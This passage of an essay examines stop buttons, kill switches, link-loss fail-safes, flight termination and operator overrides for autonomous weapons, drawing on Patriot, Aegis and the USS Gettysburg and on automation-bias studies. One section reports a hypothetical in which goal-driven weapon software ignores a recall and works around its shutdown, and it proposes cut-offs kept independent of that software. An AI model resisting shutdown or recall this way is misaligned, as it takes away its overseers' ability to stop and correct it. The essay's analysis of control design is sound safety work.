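In July, a drone boat stalled during another test. While officials were trying to fix a software fault, a second drone boat hit the stalled boat's starboard side, vaulted over its deck and crashed back into the water, according to Dawn's *The US Navy is building a drone fleet to take on China* (2025), a republished Reuters report. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) describes a video in which the first boat is adrift and the second approaches at high speed. A person with direct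 knowledge told Reuters that both accidents came from a mix of human error and software failures, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' onboard systems and external autonomy software.

Many designers would say the stalled boat was in a safe state, but it was an obstacle to a boat that was still moving. ISO addresses this problem through a stop button's "span of control", meaning the machinery the button covers. By default a button covers the whole machine. Designers may divide linked machinery between several buttons if stopping everything would create new dangers, but people must be able to tell which button covers what. For a group of armed drones, a single button might shut down a whole defensive screen, while separate buttons might leave the operator searching for the right one. The Department of Defense recommends that each machine in a group also have its own abort,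 in case one fails to respond to a command sent to the whole group.

### One action or two

ISO calls for a single action to trigger an emergency stop. But for weapons, the Department of Defense gives the example of a kill or abort switch that needs two separate actions in a fixed order, so that nobody triggers it by accident. Test ranges also use two steps. A missile's receiver must accept a command to arm the termination system before it will accept the command to terminate.

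The difference exists because an accidental stop in a factory interrupts production, whereas an accidental shutdown in a firefight may leave a squad without cover. But two actions take longer than one, especially with cold hands and under fire, and the operator may be trying to stop a gun that is swinging towards a friendly soldier. The department's partial remedy is to put the switch in the same place on every machine, with an interface that lets the operator complete both actions in time.

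A sensible compromise would be to require more actions for results that are harder to reverse. Holding fire or halting the tracks could take one press, since the crew can resume within seconds, while disabling or destroying the weapon could take two. The guide treats "kill/abort" as one kind of switch, but soldiers who want a stop that is quick to use and hard to trigger by accident would probably need the two separated.

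### Stop commands and permission signals

A stop button on a controller is useful only if its signal reaches the weapon, usually by radio. Engineers can set up that connection in two ways. One uses a stop command, and the weapon carries on until it receives it. The other uses a permission signal, in which the operator's equipment keeps sending a "continue" message and the weapon stops by itself if the messages cease for longer than a set time. A lawnmower whose engine cuts out when the user lets go of the handle works the second way.

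If the radio link works 90% of the time, a single stop command sent at a random moment has a one-in-ten chance of failing. The controller can keep resending it, so the harm depends on how long the outage lasts. Suppose outages are equally likely to end at any moment. If they average one second, a blocked command gets through after one more second on average, and a drone flying at 30 m/s travels 30 m in that time. If they average a minute, the drone travels 1.8 km.

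A permission signal limits that distance. With a 5-second timer, the drone continues for at most 5 seconds after the last message, or 150 m at the same speed. But every outage longer than 5 seconds aborts the mission, even if nobody wanted to stop it. The probability that an outage outlasts the timer is e^(−T/m), where T is the length of the timer and m is the average length of an outage. The table applies this formula to three links that each work 90% of the time, assuming that the weapon can resume after an abort.

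| Average outage | Outages per hour | Unwanted aborts per hour, 5-second timer | Unwanted aborts per hour, 10-second timer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 second | 360 | 2.4 | 0.02 |
| 10 seconds | 36 | 22 | 13 |
| 1 minute | 6 | 5.5 | 5.1 |

When outages are brief, doubling the timer nearly eliminates unwanted aborts, but it lets the drone fly up to 300 m without contact instead of 150 m. When outages last a minute, the longer timer hardly helps. Cutting unwanted aborts to about one every three hours would then require a three-minute timer, which would let the drone fly 5.4 km without contact. Engineers therefore need to know how long the outages last, not just that the link is up 90% of the time, before they can choose a design.

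Outages caused by jamming are not random. The enemy jams hardest around the things it wants to protect, so the link is most likely to fail where the weapon is about to fire, and a stop command could fail far more often than one time in ten. A weapon that needs a permission signal would stop reliably, but anyone with a strong enough jammer could disarm it. Ukrainian and Russian units face heavy jamming every day, and a drone that aborts after 5 seconds without a signal would be of little use to them. Russia's AI Molniya avoids the problem by having no control antenna, so it can receive neither a stop command nor a permission signal.

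The better choice depends on what lies in the weapon's path. Over open sea with only warships about, a missed stop command may be a tolerable risk. Over a town or friendly trenches, an abort caused by the enemy is much less bad than an attack nobody can call off. A weapon could use both designs in turn, requiring permission while it flies over its own side's positions and dropping the requirement once it crosses a line on the map. This would protect the soldiers who launch it but not civilians beyond the line.

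The Department of Defense prefers the permission signal but does not insist on it. It recommends that a machine revert to a safe state after an unexpected loss of contact lasts for a preset time, and that the controller notify the operator immediately. The machine should be able to tell an unexpected loss from a planned one, so that a weapon can still fly in deliberate radio silence. During unexpected communications problems, it should not pick new targets on its own. Targets already confirmed by an operator can remain approved, but the approval should expire after a time that suits the mission. The approval then works as a permission signal with a very long timer, and a jammer cannot cancel it.

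### After the link drops

When its timer runs out, a weapon could first hold its fire, then circle or return to where it last had contact, and disable itself only if contact is still not restored. Starting with the mildest response makes a short timer less disruptive, because a brief outage interrupts the mission without ending it.

Designers have to choose these responses before launch. The department warns that a drone without programmed return points could fly on out of range. It also describes a ground vehicle that lost its signal and retreated to a preset point at reduced speed, using sensors to avoid backing into obstacles. The department lists the return of an unsafe machine to base among its main safety concerns. For example, a drone might receive an order to fire, then lose contact and turn back. If it regains the link on the way, the old order must not take effect over its own airfield.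 The department advises designers to consider time limits on safety-significant commands and on undelivered messages.

Civil aviation has the same problem and is working towards standard procedures for uncrewed aircraft that lose their control link. Unmanned Airspace describes guidance, known as DO-400, that would make these procedures comparable to those pilots already follow when their radio fails. Predictable behaviour helps air traffic controllers, but in a military drone it also helps the enemy, who can wait for it along its route home.

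The operator of a loitering munition usually stops an attack with a wave-off, which makes the munition break off its dive, climb and circle again. A wave-off sent too late in the dive will not prevent the strike. If the video takes half a second to arrive, the operator takes a second to react and the command takes another half second, a munition diving at 50 m/s travels 100 m before it begins to pull up.

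A successful wave-off leaves an armed munition in the air with a draining battery. If it cannot land, the crew has to find another target, crash it somewhere empty or blow it up. The Department of Defense recommends that self-destruction leave no unexploded ordnance and not damage other unmanned machines. It also recommends warning the operator beforehand and allowing the operator to override the decision, neither of which is possible when the weapon is out of contact.

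### Stops that need no link

Timers and geographic limits work without a radio link because they are on board the weapon. A timer can end the weapon's search after 20 minutes, and a geographic limit can end it at the edge of an area. A physical event can also trigger self-destruction. On the first Ariane 5 flight, in June 1996, a software error swung the rocket's nozzles to one side, and the resulting forces tore a booster away from the main stage. The separation triggered the self-destruct system about 40 seconds into the flight.

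The most developed form of this idea is the autonomous flight termination system, a computer on board a rocket or missile that ends the flight if the vehicle breaks preset safety limits. The Range Commanders Council lets such a system replace the usual radio-controlled one only with specific approval for each mission, vehicle and range. The computer must have at least two independent sources of tracking data, and under the standard solution they may not drop out for more than three seconds at a time. A drone flying at 30 m/s covers 90 m in three seconds, so its preset boundary would have to be at least 90 m inside the real limit, plus the distance the drone glides after shutting down.

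The enemy can also interfere with the tracking data. A weapon that relies on satellite navigation alone may miscalculate its position if the signal is jammed or faked, and its boundary is then off by the same distance. Cameras that compare the ground with stored images are harder to fool, but they need recognisable terrain.

Limits of this kind are the only way to stop a drone that has no antenna. They can confine the weapon to a place and a period, but they can't respond to something its crew did not foresee, such as an ambulance driving into the search area. A soldier needs a communications link to the weapon to intervene when something looks wrong.

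### How reliable a stop can be

The council wants termination systems to work at least 999 times in 1,000, with 95% statistical confidence. Demonstrating that by testing alone would take about 3,000 trials in a row without a failure. No missile programme could afford this, so the council instead accepts compliance with its detailed rules on design, component tests and checks before flight. Each system needs its own power source and backups, and no fault in the rest of the vehicle may disable it. The radio signal has to be at least 12 decibels, or about 16 times, stronger than the minimum for reliable operation.

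Ranges can also use a permission signal, which they call a loss-of-command-link fail-safe. The receiver ends the flight if it gets no signal for a preset time. Two receivers can be linked so that neither acts unless both have lost contact or power, which reduces false terminations. The council tolerates the remaining ones if the organisation that owns the vehicle accepts the risk to its mission, estimates how often they will happen and shows that they will not endanger people.

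This works because a false termination on a range destroys only one test vehicle over an empty area. At the front, the enemy is jamming the link, friendly troops may be underneath, and the unit may depend on the weapon that has just destroyed itself. Engineers can make the cut-off itself extremely reliable, as range systems show, but the radio link is much harder to guarantee in wartime. A 99.9% reliable receiver on a link that is up 90% of the time still misses about one stop command in ten.

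### Who holds the switch

On US test ranges, range safety staff control a missile's termination system, so the people who want the flight to succeed do not decide when to end it. The safety staff operate the consoles themselves, and the launching organisation may not activate the system without their approval. When a remotely piloted aircraft has an independent termination system as well as its ordinary control link, the independent system takes priority.

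A platoon in combat would struggle to spare an officer just to watch for trouble, and the operator is often the only person with a live view of the weapon. But the operator may be absorbed in the attack, and a soldier walking beside an armed robot may see the danger first. The Department of Defense suggests that designers consider letting several operators stop the firing during range tests and training. In battle, each extra switch adds to the risk that someone will press one by accident or that the enemy will capture one.

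The commander needs some power to stop the weapon too. The department distinguishes the person in command, who can authorise or revoke control, from the person or software controlling the machine at the time. Operators must always be able to take back control from the software. A company commander who holds the weapon centrally and lends it to platoons, as most of the surveyed soldiers preferred, would therefore have to decide in advance whether a platoon can stop it without asking. There seems little reason for anyone near the weapon to need permission for a reversible hold on firing. Self-destruction is different, because the company loses equipment and people nearby may be in danger.

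### Keeping the enemy off the switch

Any control that lets a weapon's owner stop it from a distance might also let an enemy stop it. The department's examples include an attacker who takes over an unmanned boat and rams it into the ship that launched it, and one who tampers with a boat's video so that the crew sees false threats. The second attacker can mislead the person holding the stop switch without tampering with the switch itself.

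Rocket ranges have long had to guard against outsiders taking over the destruct channel. Under launch rules from the US aviation regulator, the FAA (2008), when a ground station switches from one transmitter to another, the signal must not disappear long enough for an unauthorised transmitter to capture the destruct system.

The usual defence is authentication, which means the weapon acts only on messages that carry proof of who sent them and ignores replayed recordings of old ones. An attacker who breaks the authentication can forge a stop command and disable the weapon. If the weapon instead needs a continuing permission signal to operate, the attacker can forge that signal and keep the weapon going after its owner has tried to stop it by no longer sending the signal. A design that is safe against jamming can therefore become dangerous if someone steals the key. A separate stop command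 that overrides any permission would reduce this danger, as long as it can get through.

Strict authentication can also reject a genuine stop command because noise has corrupted it or because the unit has outdated keys. The check could be weaker for stopping than for firing, since a wrong stop is usually less harmful than a wrong shot, but an enemy would quickly exploit that to stop a gun giving cover whenever its crew needed it most. A captured controller is a simpler threat. Units can limit it by cancelling the controller's keys when it goes missing and by giving each controller authority over only a few weapons, since the theft of a single key that disables every weapon in the army could let an enemy disable them all.

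### Software that might not obey

A stop signal can reach a weapon and still fail if the software does not act on it. Colijn and Podar (2025), in *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems*, argue that diplomats have overlooked this risk in talks on autonomous weapons. A system that pursues a goal may treat a shutdown as an obstacle and work around it. It can do this without any wish to survive, as long as it recognises that it cannot complete its task once it is off. In their scenario, commanders try to recall a weapon after a crisis has eased, but the weapon disregards the recall because its objective is to "defend at all costs".

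The scenario is invented, and Colijn and Podar present no test of a weapon that behaved this way. A munition that matches radar signals against a stored profile does not make plans, so it cannot work around a stop. The concern is greater for software that plans several steps ahead and can account for its own shutdown. A better-worded objective would help in that case, but designers would be relying on the software they were worried about.

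A more robust design keeps the cut-off independent of that software. The receiver for the stop signal can have its own battery and connect directly to the firing circuit and the engine, bypassing the program that chooses targets. Test ranges already do roughly this. Under the Range Commanders Council's standard solution, the terminate signal goes straight from the receiver to the devices that end the flight. The Department of Defense likewise recommends separating safety software from the rest, for example by running a ground vehicle's stability checks on a different processor from its navigation. It wants machines never to override a human request to regain control. It also admits that it is "completely unknown" whether designers can build fully autonomous machines whose goals don't diverge from those of their users.

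Separation is worth having even if the objection is wrong, because a crashed program may also fail to respond to a stop command, as a scheming one might. But it adds weight and cost, which matter on a plywood drone that an army buys by the thousand.

Even with a separate receiver, the software that steers the weapon could take it behind a hill, where a stop command cannot reach it. A permission signal would solve this problem, since the weapon would stop when the messages ceased, but it would make the weapon vulnerable to jamming again. The operator also needs to know when to use the cut-off. If the display gets its information from the targeting software, a fault in that software can make the weapon appear to be working normally, so the operator sees no reason to stop it.

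## Overriding a single attack

An override lets a person refuse, change or reverse one of a weapon's decisions while the weapon keeps running, whereas a stop halts the whole machine or one of its main functions. If an air-defence battery is about to fire at a friendly jet during a missile attack, the crew needs an override, because a stop would also shut down the launchers that protect everyone else.

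Refusing a target is the simplest kind of override, since the operator needs only a good reason to doubt the target. Changing the target is harder, because the operator has to find another one and judge whether attacking it would be lawful and worthwhile. Reversing a decision means calling off an attack that has already begun, as when an operator waves off a loitering munition. Patriot, the US Army's main air and missile defence system, lets its crew abort an interceptor in flight, according to Hawley's *Patriot Wars* (2017). Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, has worked on air-defence systems for more than 35 years, and much of what outsiders know about overrides in combat comes from his reports.

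### Consent and exception

*The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005) reproduces the engineer Thomas Sheridan's ten-level scale of automation. At level 1 the computer offers no help, and at level 10 it acts alone and ignores the operator. Control by consent is level 5, and control by exception, which gives the operator a limited time to veto, is level 6. At level 7 the computer acts first and informs the operator afterwards. A level 6 weapon effectively operates at level 7 if the veto period is too short for anyone to use.

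Patriot offers both kinds of control: consent in its semi-automatic mode and exception in its automatic mode.

| What the operator does | Control by consent | Control by exception |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Approves in time | Attack | Attack |
| Refuses in time | No attack | No attack |
| Nothing | No attack | Attack |
| Decides too late | No attack, and the target may escape | Attack, whatever the operator decided |

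The modes differ only when the operator responds late or not at all. The choice between them therefore determines which error occurs when the operator is tired, distracted or overloaded.

Suppose the weapon picks a proper target with probability p, a wrong attack does harm W, and letting a real threat through does harm M. If the operator is equally likely to stay silent whether the weapon is right or wrong, consent is the better mode when (1 − p) × W is greater than p × M. If the weapon is right nine times in ten, consent is better only when a wrong attack does more than nine times as much harm as a missed threat. How often the operator stays silent affects how much harm follows, but not which mode causes less.

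When a drone hunts supply trucks, missing a target usually does little harm and a wrong target may be a bus, so requiring the operator's consent is the obvious choice. But a warship with a missile seconds away may be lost if the threat is missed. The formula leaves out the danger that an operator asked for consent may approve a wrong target because the machine proposed it.

### What an override needs

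To override an attack, the operator must notice that the weapon has selected a target, understand enough to see that the choice is wrong, have the authority to refuse it, and do so in time. The weapon must also receive the refusal over a working link. If each of these five conditions held 90% of the time, independently of the others, all five would hold only 59% of the time (0.9⁵). An override can therefore be unreliable even if the weapon has a well-placed veto button and a good radio.

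Time is the easiest of these to calculate. Suppose a drone under control by exception flies at 30 m/s and picks a target 300 m away, so it will strike in 10 seconds. The link delays the picture and the command by 1 second in total. The operator takes 3 seconds to notice the new target, 4 to judge it and 1 to press the button. That totals 9 seconds, leaving a margin of 1 second. If the operator hesitates for 2 more seconds, the veto arrives after the strike.

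At 50 m/s the same drone arrives in 6 seconds, 3 seconds before the veto. An operator who is already watching the target saves the 3 seconds of noticing it, but the veto then arrives at the same moment as the drone, leaving no time to pull out of the dive. To restore a 1-second margin for an operator who has to notice the target first, the drone would need to select it from 500 m away, which requires a better sensor. The designer could also make the drone circle once before attacking, but this gives the enemy time to shoot it down or hide.

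Under control by consent, if the operator is slow to approve an attack, the drone at 50 m/s flies past the target without attacking, though it may be able to come round again. Control by exception is usually used against incoming missiles, which leave the least time for a veto.

### Two friendly aircraft

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot units engaged 11 targets. They intercepted nine ballistic missiles, but the other two targets were a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, and three airmen died. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, a review of the Army's programme for fitting equipment to its users, puts the share of engagements that hit friendly aircraft at 18%.

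Patriot's software classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars and so threatens the Patriot crew. The rules allowed the crew to fire in self-defence, and they had less than ten seconds to decide. The software was only partly at fault. According to New Lines Magazine's *A 'Friendly Fire' Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* (2026), inquiries found that the Tornado's transponder had failed to identify it as friendly, and that the Patriot crew apparently lacked equipment that might have prevented the shootdown.

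After this, commanders wanted a second look before Patriot fired, so they improvised a form of control by consent. They left the system in automatic mode but had units put their launchers on standby, so nothing could fire until someone brought a launcher back to ready.

The improvisation contributed to the second shootdown. Electromagnetic interference produced a false radar track that looked like a ballistic missile. The tactical director, the officer running the fight from the battalion's command post, ordered the units to bring their launchers to ready, meaning only to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready. Hawley thinks the tactical director either did not know about the mode or forgot it under pressure. The interceptor reached the place where the missile should have been, searched with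 its own seeker, and found the F/A-18.

An Army board of inquiry recommended reprimanding the tactical director because it judged that there had been enough evidence to abort the interceptor after launch. Hawley considers this hindsight bias. The crew had fired at what the system had classified as a ballistic missile, and he doubts they knew for certain at the time that they had engaged a friendly jet. The two views may be compatible, because the evidence may have been in the system without anyone having put it together in the seconds available. In that case the crew had an abort button and the authority to press it, but didn't know they had a reason to.

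### Why the crews trusted the machine

Major General Michael Vane, who headed the Army's air-defence centre, asked the laboratory how the branch had got into this position. He complained of a "lack of vigilance" among operators and described their job as almost 24 hours of boredom followed by a minute of panic.

Hawley's explanation starts decades before the war, when engineers adapted Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, a missile-defence system of the early 1970s. Safeguard was built to intercept missiles at the edge of space at the start of a nuclear war. Few friendly aircraft fly there, and an army in a nuclear war will tolerate many mistakes. Patriot works lower down, among aircraft of all kinds, where objects are much easier to confuse. Its first users were told not to use the automatic mode. Then Patriot appeared to do well against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991, and the Army came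 to rely on that mode.

Hawley calls the Patriot designers' mistake "undisciplined automation". They automated what they could and left the rest to the operators, without working out what that involved or whether people could do it. The automatic mode was close to all or nothing, with few points for an operator to influence a decision. Tests had repeatedly shown that Patriot misclassified some aircraft, but the warning did not reach the people who trained the crews.

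After 1991 the Army made the operators' job harder by cutting their training and putting less experienced people in the crews. It taught them set drills, although the task required them to question what they saw, and its culture valued quick reactions and "trusting the system without question". Hawley warned against this in an unpublished 1992 paper. He says one of the lead specialists on the inquiry told him that he had predicted everything that happened. Hawley is not a neutral judge of his own warning, but the Army's board and the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, made similar criticisms.

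*Machine Failing*, an article in the *Texas National Security Review*, puts more weight on the way the military buys software. Contractors write it to fixed requirements, and soldiers try it only near the end, when changes are expensive. The article quotes Hawley on an early Patriot interface so sensitive that an insect landing on it could change the settings. The Army had already spent the money, so it fielded the interface anyway. Hawley also blames a development process that cannot return to earlier stages, and he and the article differ mainly in what they would fix first. The Patriot needed both a less sensitive interface and drills that taught crews to doubt a false track.

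### What the Army changed

The most immediate change came after the second shootdown, when the US Air Force, which controlled Patriot's operations, barred the units from firing without its specific approval for each shot, even in self-defence. This made a third friendly shootdown much less likely, but Hawley points out that a ballistic missile often arrives before approval can. In his words, the decision more or less took Patriot out of the fight, and by luck Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles. Similar restrictions were still in force in 2017.

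Engineers also replaced the improvised standby arrangement, which depended on everyone remembering what "ready" meant, with a control called Weapon Safe. Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone* (2011), another article by Hawley, explains that Weapon Safe has the same effect as putting the launchers on standby, without the drawbacks. The operator must explicitly consent to each engagement.

With the 2003 figures, p is 9/11, so consent is the better choice for Patriot only if a wrong attack is more than 4.5 times as bad as a missed missile. The two wrong attacks killed three people. In 1991, a timing error in Patriot's software let a single Scud through, and it killed 28 soldiers in a barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia. Few missiles do that much damage, and 11 engagements are too few to estimate p reliably, but the comparison gives some support for keeping the automatic mode for ballistic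 missiles. Nine of the ten tracks that crews engaged as ballistic missiles were real, while the only one they engaged as an anti-radiation missile was the Tornado. A weapon could use exception for one class of target and consent for another.

The Army also tried to improve the crew's understanding. A Patriot crew had been two people in a van. A new Fire Coordination Center at battalion level would bring together more people and information before a shot, much like the combat information center of a Navy cruiser. The risk was that more people would need more time, and the Army planned to test whether the center could be both more accurate and fast enough.

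The 2006 test was discouraging. Crews completed their scheduled training without reaching the required standard, and in the test itself Hawley's team found that friendly shootdowns, and the conditions that lead to them, occurred too often. The new software and command centre had not made up for what the operators lacked.

Later changes to training partly addressed the problem. Instructors added incidents like those of 2003 and taught crews how to query the system's classifications. Hawley's team also built a trial course around deliberate practice, in which experts put trainees through hard cases and corrected them. The trial went well and units bought some of the equipment, but the Army did not rebuild its training around the method and kept moving operators to other jobs before they became expert. In 2017 Hawley reported that mistakes like those of 2003 still occurred in tests, particularly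 when events did not follow the script.

### The Navy's Aegis

Aegis, the combat system on US cruisers and destroyers, can also detect, track and engage targets automatically. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes the Army's practice with Patriot as biased towards the system and the Navy's with Aegis as biased towards the human. It concludes that organisations can use much the same technology in very different ways, depending on their training, doctrine and procedures.

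Favouring human judgement over the machine can also cause accidents, because people may override a machine that is right. In 1988 the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board. The Navy's inquiry found that the ship's data showed the airliner climbing, while members of the crew reported that it was descending towards them. If they had trusted the machine more, they might have held their fire.

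The case of the cruiser USS Gettysburg shows what can happen when a crew decides whether to fire without understanding the situation. In late December 2024, after a day of strikes and counter-attacks in the Red Sea, the cruiser fired two missiles at two F/A-18s returning to the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman. The first missile destroyed one jet after both aviators had ejected. The second passed one or two plane lengths behind the other jet. The cruiser's crew targeted a third jet but did not fire at it, according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025).

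The captain decided to shoot, so a person was "in the loop" in the ordinary sense, but he believed he was looking at enemy cruise missiles. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the watchstanders did not know the equipment for identifying friendly aircraft was not working. The data link between the ships and aircraft had been down for about three hours that evening. The ship had reduced its radar coverage so that a helicopter could land, and the crew thought all friendly aircraft were already back on board. Requiring the captain's approval therefore did not prevent the shootdown.

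The accident also provides a rare timed record of a failure to intervene. At 11:25 p.m. Greenwich time, the strike group's military lawyer noticed the first sign of the mistake, friendly markings on what was supposed to be a missile. Somebody called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." Yet the battle watch captain did not order anyone to break off, hold fire or cease fire for almost five minutes. Other people called for a cease-fire, but TWZ reports that the crew ignored the calls or did not hear them.

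Because both launches came between 11:25 and 11:26, even a fairly quick order would have been too late for the first jet, though it might have prevented the second launch. After that, the delay mattered chiefly because the ship could have gone on firing. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) lists a "lack of forceful backup" among the causes, meaning that subordinates did not challenge a superior's mistake firmly enough. One remedy would be to let anyone who sees a friendly aircraft block a shot, while only the captain and a few others can approve one. This would produce some false alarms during real attacks, and a radio call would need to have an effect even if people ignored it, such as suspending the launch until the captain confirmed it again.

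The Navy held the captain responsible and relieved him, although it also found that the ship had worked with its strike group for only seven of the previous 45 days. The Navy spent more than $55 million addressing faults in the Aegis software, some of which affected many ships. The Army had modeled its Patriot fixes on a cruiser's combat information center. The Gettysburg's center had far more people and screens than the two-soldier Patriot van, but its captain still received wrong information.

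### Kuwait, 2026

On the morning of 2 March 2026, the third day of the US war with Iran, three American F-15E fighters were shot down over Kuwait. All six crew members survived. *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), a statement by CENTCOM, the US military command for the region, says that Kuwaiti air defences shot down the jets by mistake and that the cause is under investigation.

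Within days, some commentators treated the incident as a warning about automated weapons. New Lines Magazine linked it to the dangers of AI and wrote that a Kuwaiti Patriot battery was generally thought responsible. But the same article said the cause was unknown and mentioned a report suggesting that a fighter jet was responsible.

Most of the later reporting supports the explanation that a Kuwaiti fighter shot down the US F-15s. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* cites people familiar with the matter who believe that at least one Kuwaiti F/A-18 was responsible. TWZ's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Hornet Responsible For Shooting Down Three USAF F-15E Strike Eagles* (2026) relays an account from three *Wall Street Journal* sources that a single jet fired three missiles while Iranian drones were entering Kuwaiti airspace. Air Data News notes that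 neither the US command nor Kuwait has publicly confirmed which aircraft or weapon was involved.

None of this establishes that automation played a part. If a pilot fired the missiles, the pilot made the immediate decision, although faulty data from a machine could have misled them. If a Patriot battery fired them, investigators would need to know whether it was in automatic mode and what the crew saw. The incident is good evidence that friendly fire remains common when drones, missiles and allied jets share the sky, but it is not yet evidence for or against any form of human control.

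In the newest case, an American pilot ejected from an F-16 over the Strait of Hormuz on 4 December 2026. *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after 'incorrect targeting'* (Slayton, 2026) quotes a preliminary finding that another US aircraft was to blame. The finding does not mention automation, and it was not clear whether anything had hit the jet.

### Deferring to the machine

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Kahn and colleagues divide the resulting mistakes into errors of commission, in which a person follows wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the machine gave no alert. The Patriot crews made errors of commission, while the Gettysburg's crew came closer to an error of omission. They didn't know that their ship's identification equipment was down, so they probably took the lack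 of a friendly signal as evidence that the aircraft wasn't friendly.

Experiments can show how often people defer to machines, which accidents cannot, because nobody investigates the days when the operator and the machine were both right. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook and colleagues (2024) had participants act as drone operators. Participants looked at images that were hard to tell apart, judged whether each target was an enemy or a civilian, and then heard a robot's opinion before deciding whether to kill. The robot disagreed at random, yet participants changed their judgement most of the time when it did, and their accuracy suffered badly.

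Suppose, in round numbers, that a person is right 70% of the time and gives in to a random contradiction 60% of the time. When the robot disagrees, the person ends up right only 46% of the time, worse than a coin toss. It made no difference whether the robot had a body or appeared on a screen, and people trusted a more humanlike robot only slightly more.

The participants were not trained crews, and the difficult images gave them reason to doubt their own judgment, which often makes it sensible to defer to a second opinion. A soldier who plainly sees an ambulance might not defer so easily. But an operator also gets a difficult image from a diving drone and has little time to study it, so the experiment is closest to real use in the cases where an override matters most.

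In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2024) studied a larger and more varied group of 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants identified aircraft as friendly or hostile with advice from a human or an AI, described in some versions as highly competent and in others as less so. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. People who knew a little were the most prone to automation bias, and the effect levelled off among those who knew the most.

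This could be a problem for an army that gives its operators a short course and moves them on after a year or two. They might lose their healthy suspicion but not get past the point of greatest trust. However, Horowitz and Kahn did not assign people to different amounts of training. People who know a lot about AI may differ from others in many ways, so the result does not show that a longer course would cure the bias. The result also concerns knowledge of AI in general, while a Patriot operator needs to know when one particular system confuses a jet with a missile.

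Both experiments tested people who were actively making a judgement. Control by exception also requires people to stay alert when they have nothing to do, and drivers who supervise partly automated cars face a similar problem. Kahn and colleagues report that in the first fatal American crash involving Tesla's Autopilot, in 2016, the driver had been watching a film and ignored several alerts to keep his hands on the wheel. The US road-safety agency later found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse of the system apparently played a part, and it judged that the design did not keep drivers engaged. These drivers had a strong personal interest in noticing the machine's mistakes. An operator several kilometres behind the front has less, and one who watches many weapons also has less time for each.

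### When an unused override counts as control

Hawley concludes from Patriot that an automated weapon with an inadequately trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system". For roughly 20 years, US rules had required such air-defence systems to remain under "positive human control", but nobody had clearly defined the term. In his experience, developers were satisfied with a "warm body" at the console.

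This is a serious objection to any army that cites a veto button as proof of control, but the number of vetoes is a poor measure of whether the control is real. If a weapon is wrong once in 100 attacks, an excellent operator will approve about 99 of them, and an operator who approves everything will approve all 100. The two are almost impossible to tell apart by counting vetoes. If nobody has used the override for a year, the crew may not be checking the attacks, or the weapon may have made no mistakes.

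Commanders can test whether a crew has a working override by planting mistakes in an exercise. Suppose the system labels 40 targets as missiles, but 20 of them are friendly aircraft. A crew that refuses to fire on 18 of the aircraft and only one of the missiles has a working override. A crew that never refuses has none, and a crew that always refuses would let real missiles kill people on its own side. The Defense Science Board recommended something close to this test in 2004, when it called for Patriot crews to train on confusing scenarios with "unbriefed surprises". The planted errors would have to be frequent enough to measure the crew's performance, but too many might teach operators to distrust a system that is usually right.

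Defenders of human supervision reply that good training and clear authority can make an override effective. Hawley partly agrees. He points to aircraft carrier decks, nuclear submarines and air traffic control, where people manage dangerous systems with very few accidents because they stay wary and keep learning. Patriot's trial course also gave good results. But he is no longer sure what "adequately trained" means for someone who supervises a nearly autonomous weapon, and he thinks it is in many respects unreasonable to expect people to supervise a complex system reliably.

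His evidence is strongest on the failure of ordinary military training. The Army never tried thorough training for long enough to show whether it would work, so Patriot's continuing mistakes cannot prove that people are incapable of the job. They do show that an army can know about the problem for decades, suffer deaths because of it, and still leave much of it unsolved. Anyone who relies on training as the safeguard has to assume that the army will fund it every year, even in years when nothing goes wrong.

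Authority is easier to change, but it can be given to the wrong people. The tactical director in the F/A-18 shootdown had enough authority to face a reprimand but lacked the knowledge to use it well. The Air Force then moved that authority so far from the batteries that they could no longer defend themselves against a fast missile. The people who see a mistake first should probably hold the veto, while approval can stay higher up if there is time to ask for it. Crews also need to know that their commander will support a reasonable veto that turns out to be wrong, because operators will learn to let the machine shoot if the Army punishes only those who fail to fire.

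Training and authority cannot help an operator who has too little time to veto an attack. If practice halved the 4 seconds that the operator of the 50 m/s drone needs to judge a target, the veto would still take 7 seconds and miss the 6-second deadline. Control by exception is useless for such a weapon, so the unit must either require consent or settle the important questions before launch. When the operator has a few more seconds, the outcome depends on how quickly they can grasp what the weapon is about to do. They lose some of that time if they first have to work out which mode it is in, as the tactical director may have had to.

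## Showing the operator what the weapon is doing

A stop button and a veto are useful only if somebody notices that the weapon is going wrong. Suppose a ground robot's emergency stop works 999 times in 1,000, but the operator notices only half the times the robot turns its gun towards friendly troops. The stop can prevent at most half of those accidents, and making it more reliable would prevent almost no more of them.

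Soldiers wanted the weapon to "show system status", in the words of Mezzacappa's slide. That could mean anything from a battery gauge to a full explanation of why the weapon picked a target. Splitting status into four layers helps because missing information in each layer leads to a different mistake.

| Layer | What the operator needs to see | If it is missing | If it is out of date |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
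| Mode and arming | Whether the weapon is safe, needs consent, or will fire unless someone objects | The operator waits for a request for approval, and the weapon fires without one | A soldier walks in front of a gun that the screen still shows as safe |
| Health, power and link | Faults, battery, position, signal, age of the last report | The operator relies on a failed sensor, or on a stop command that cannot get through | The operator orders the drone home when it no longer has the battery to get there |
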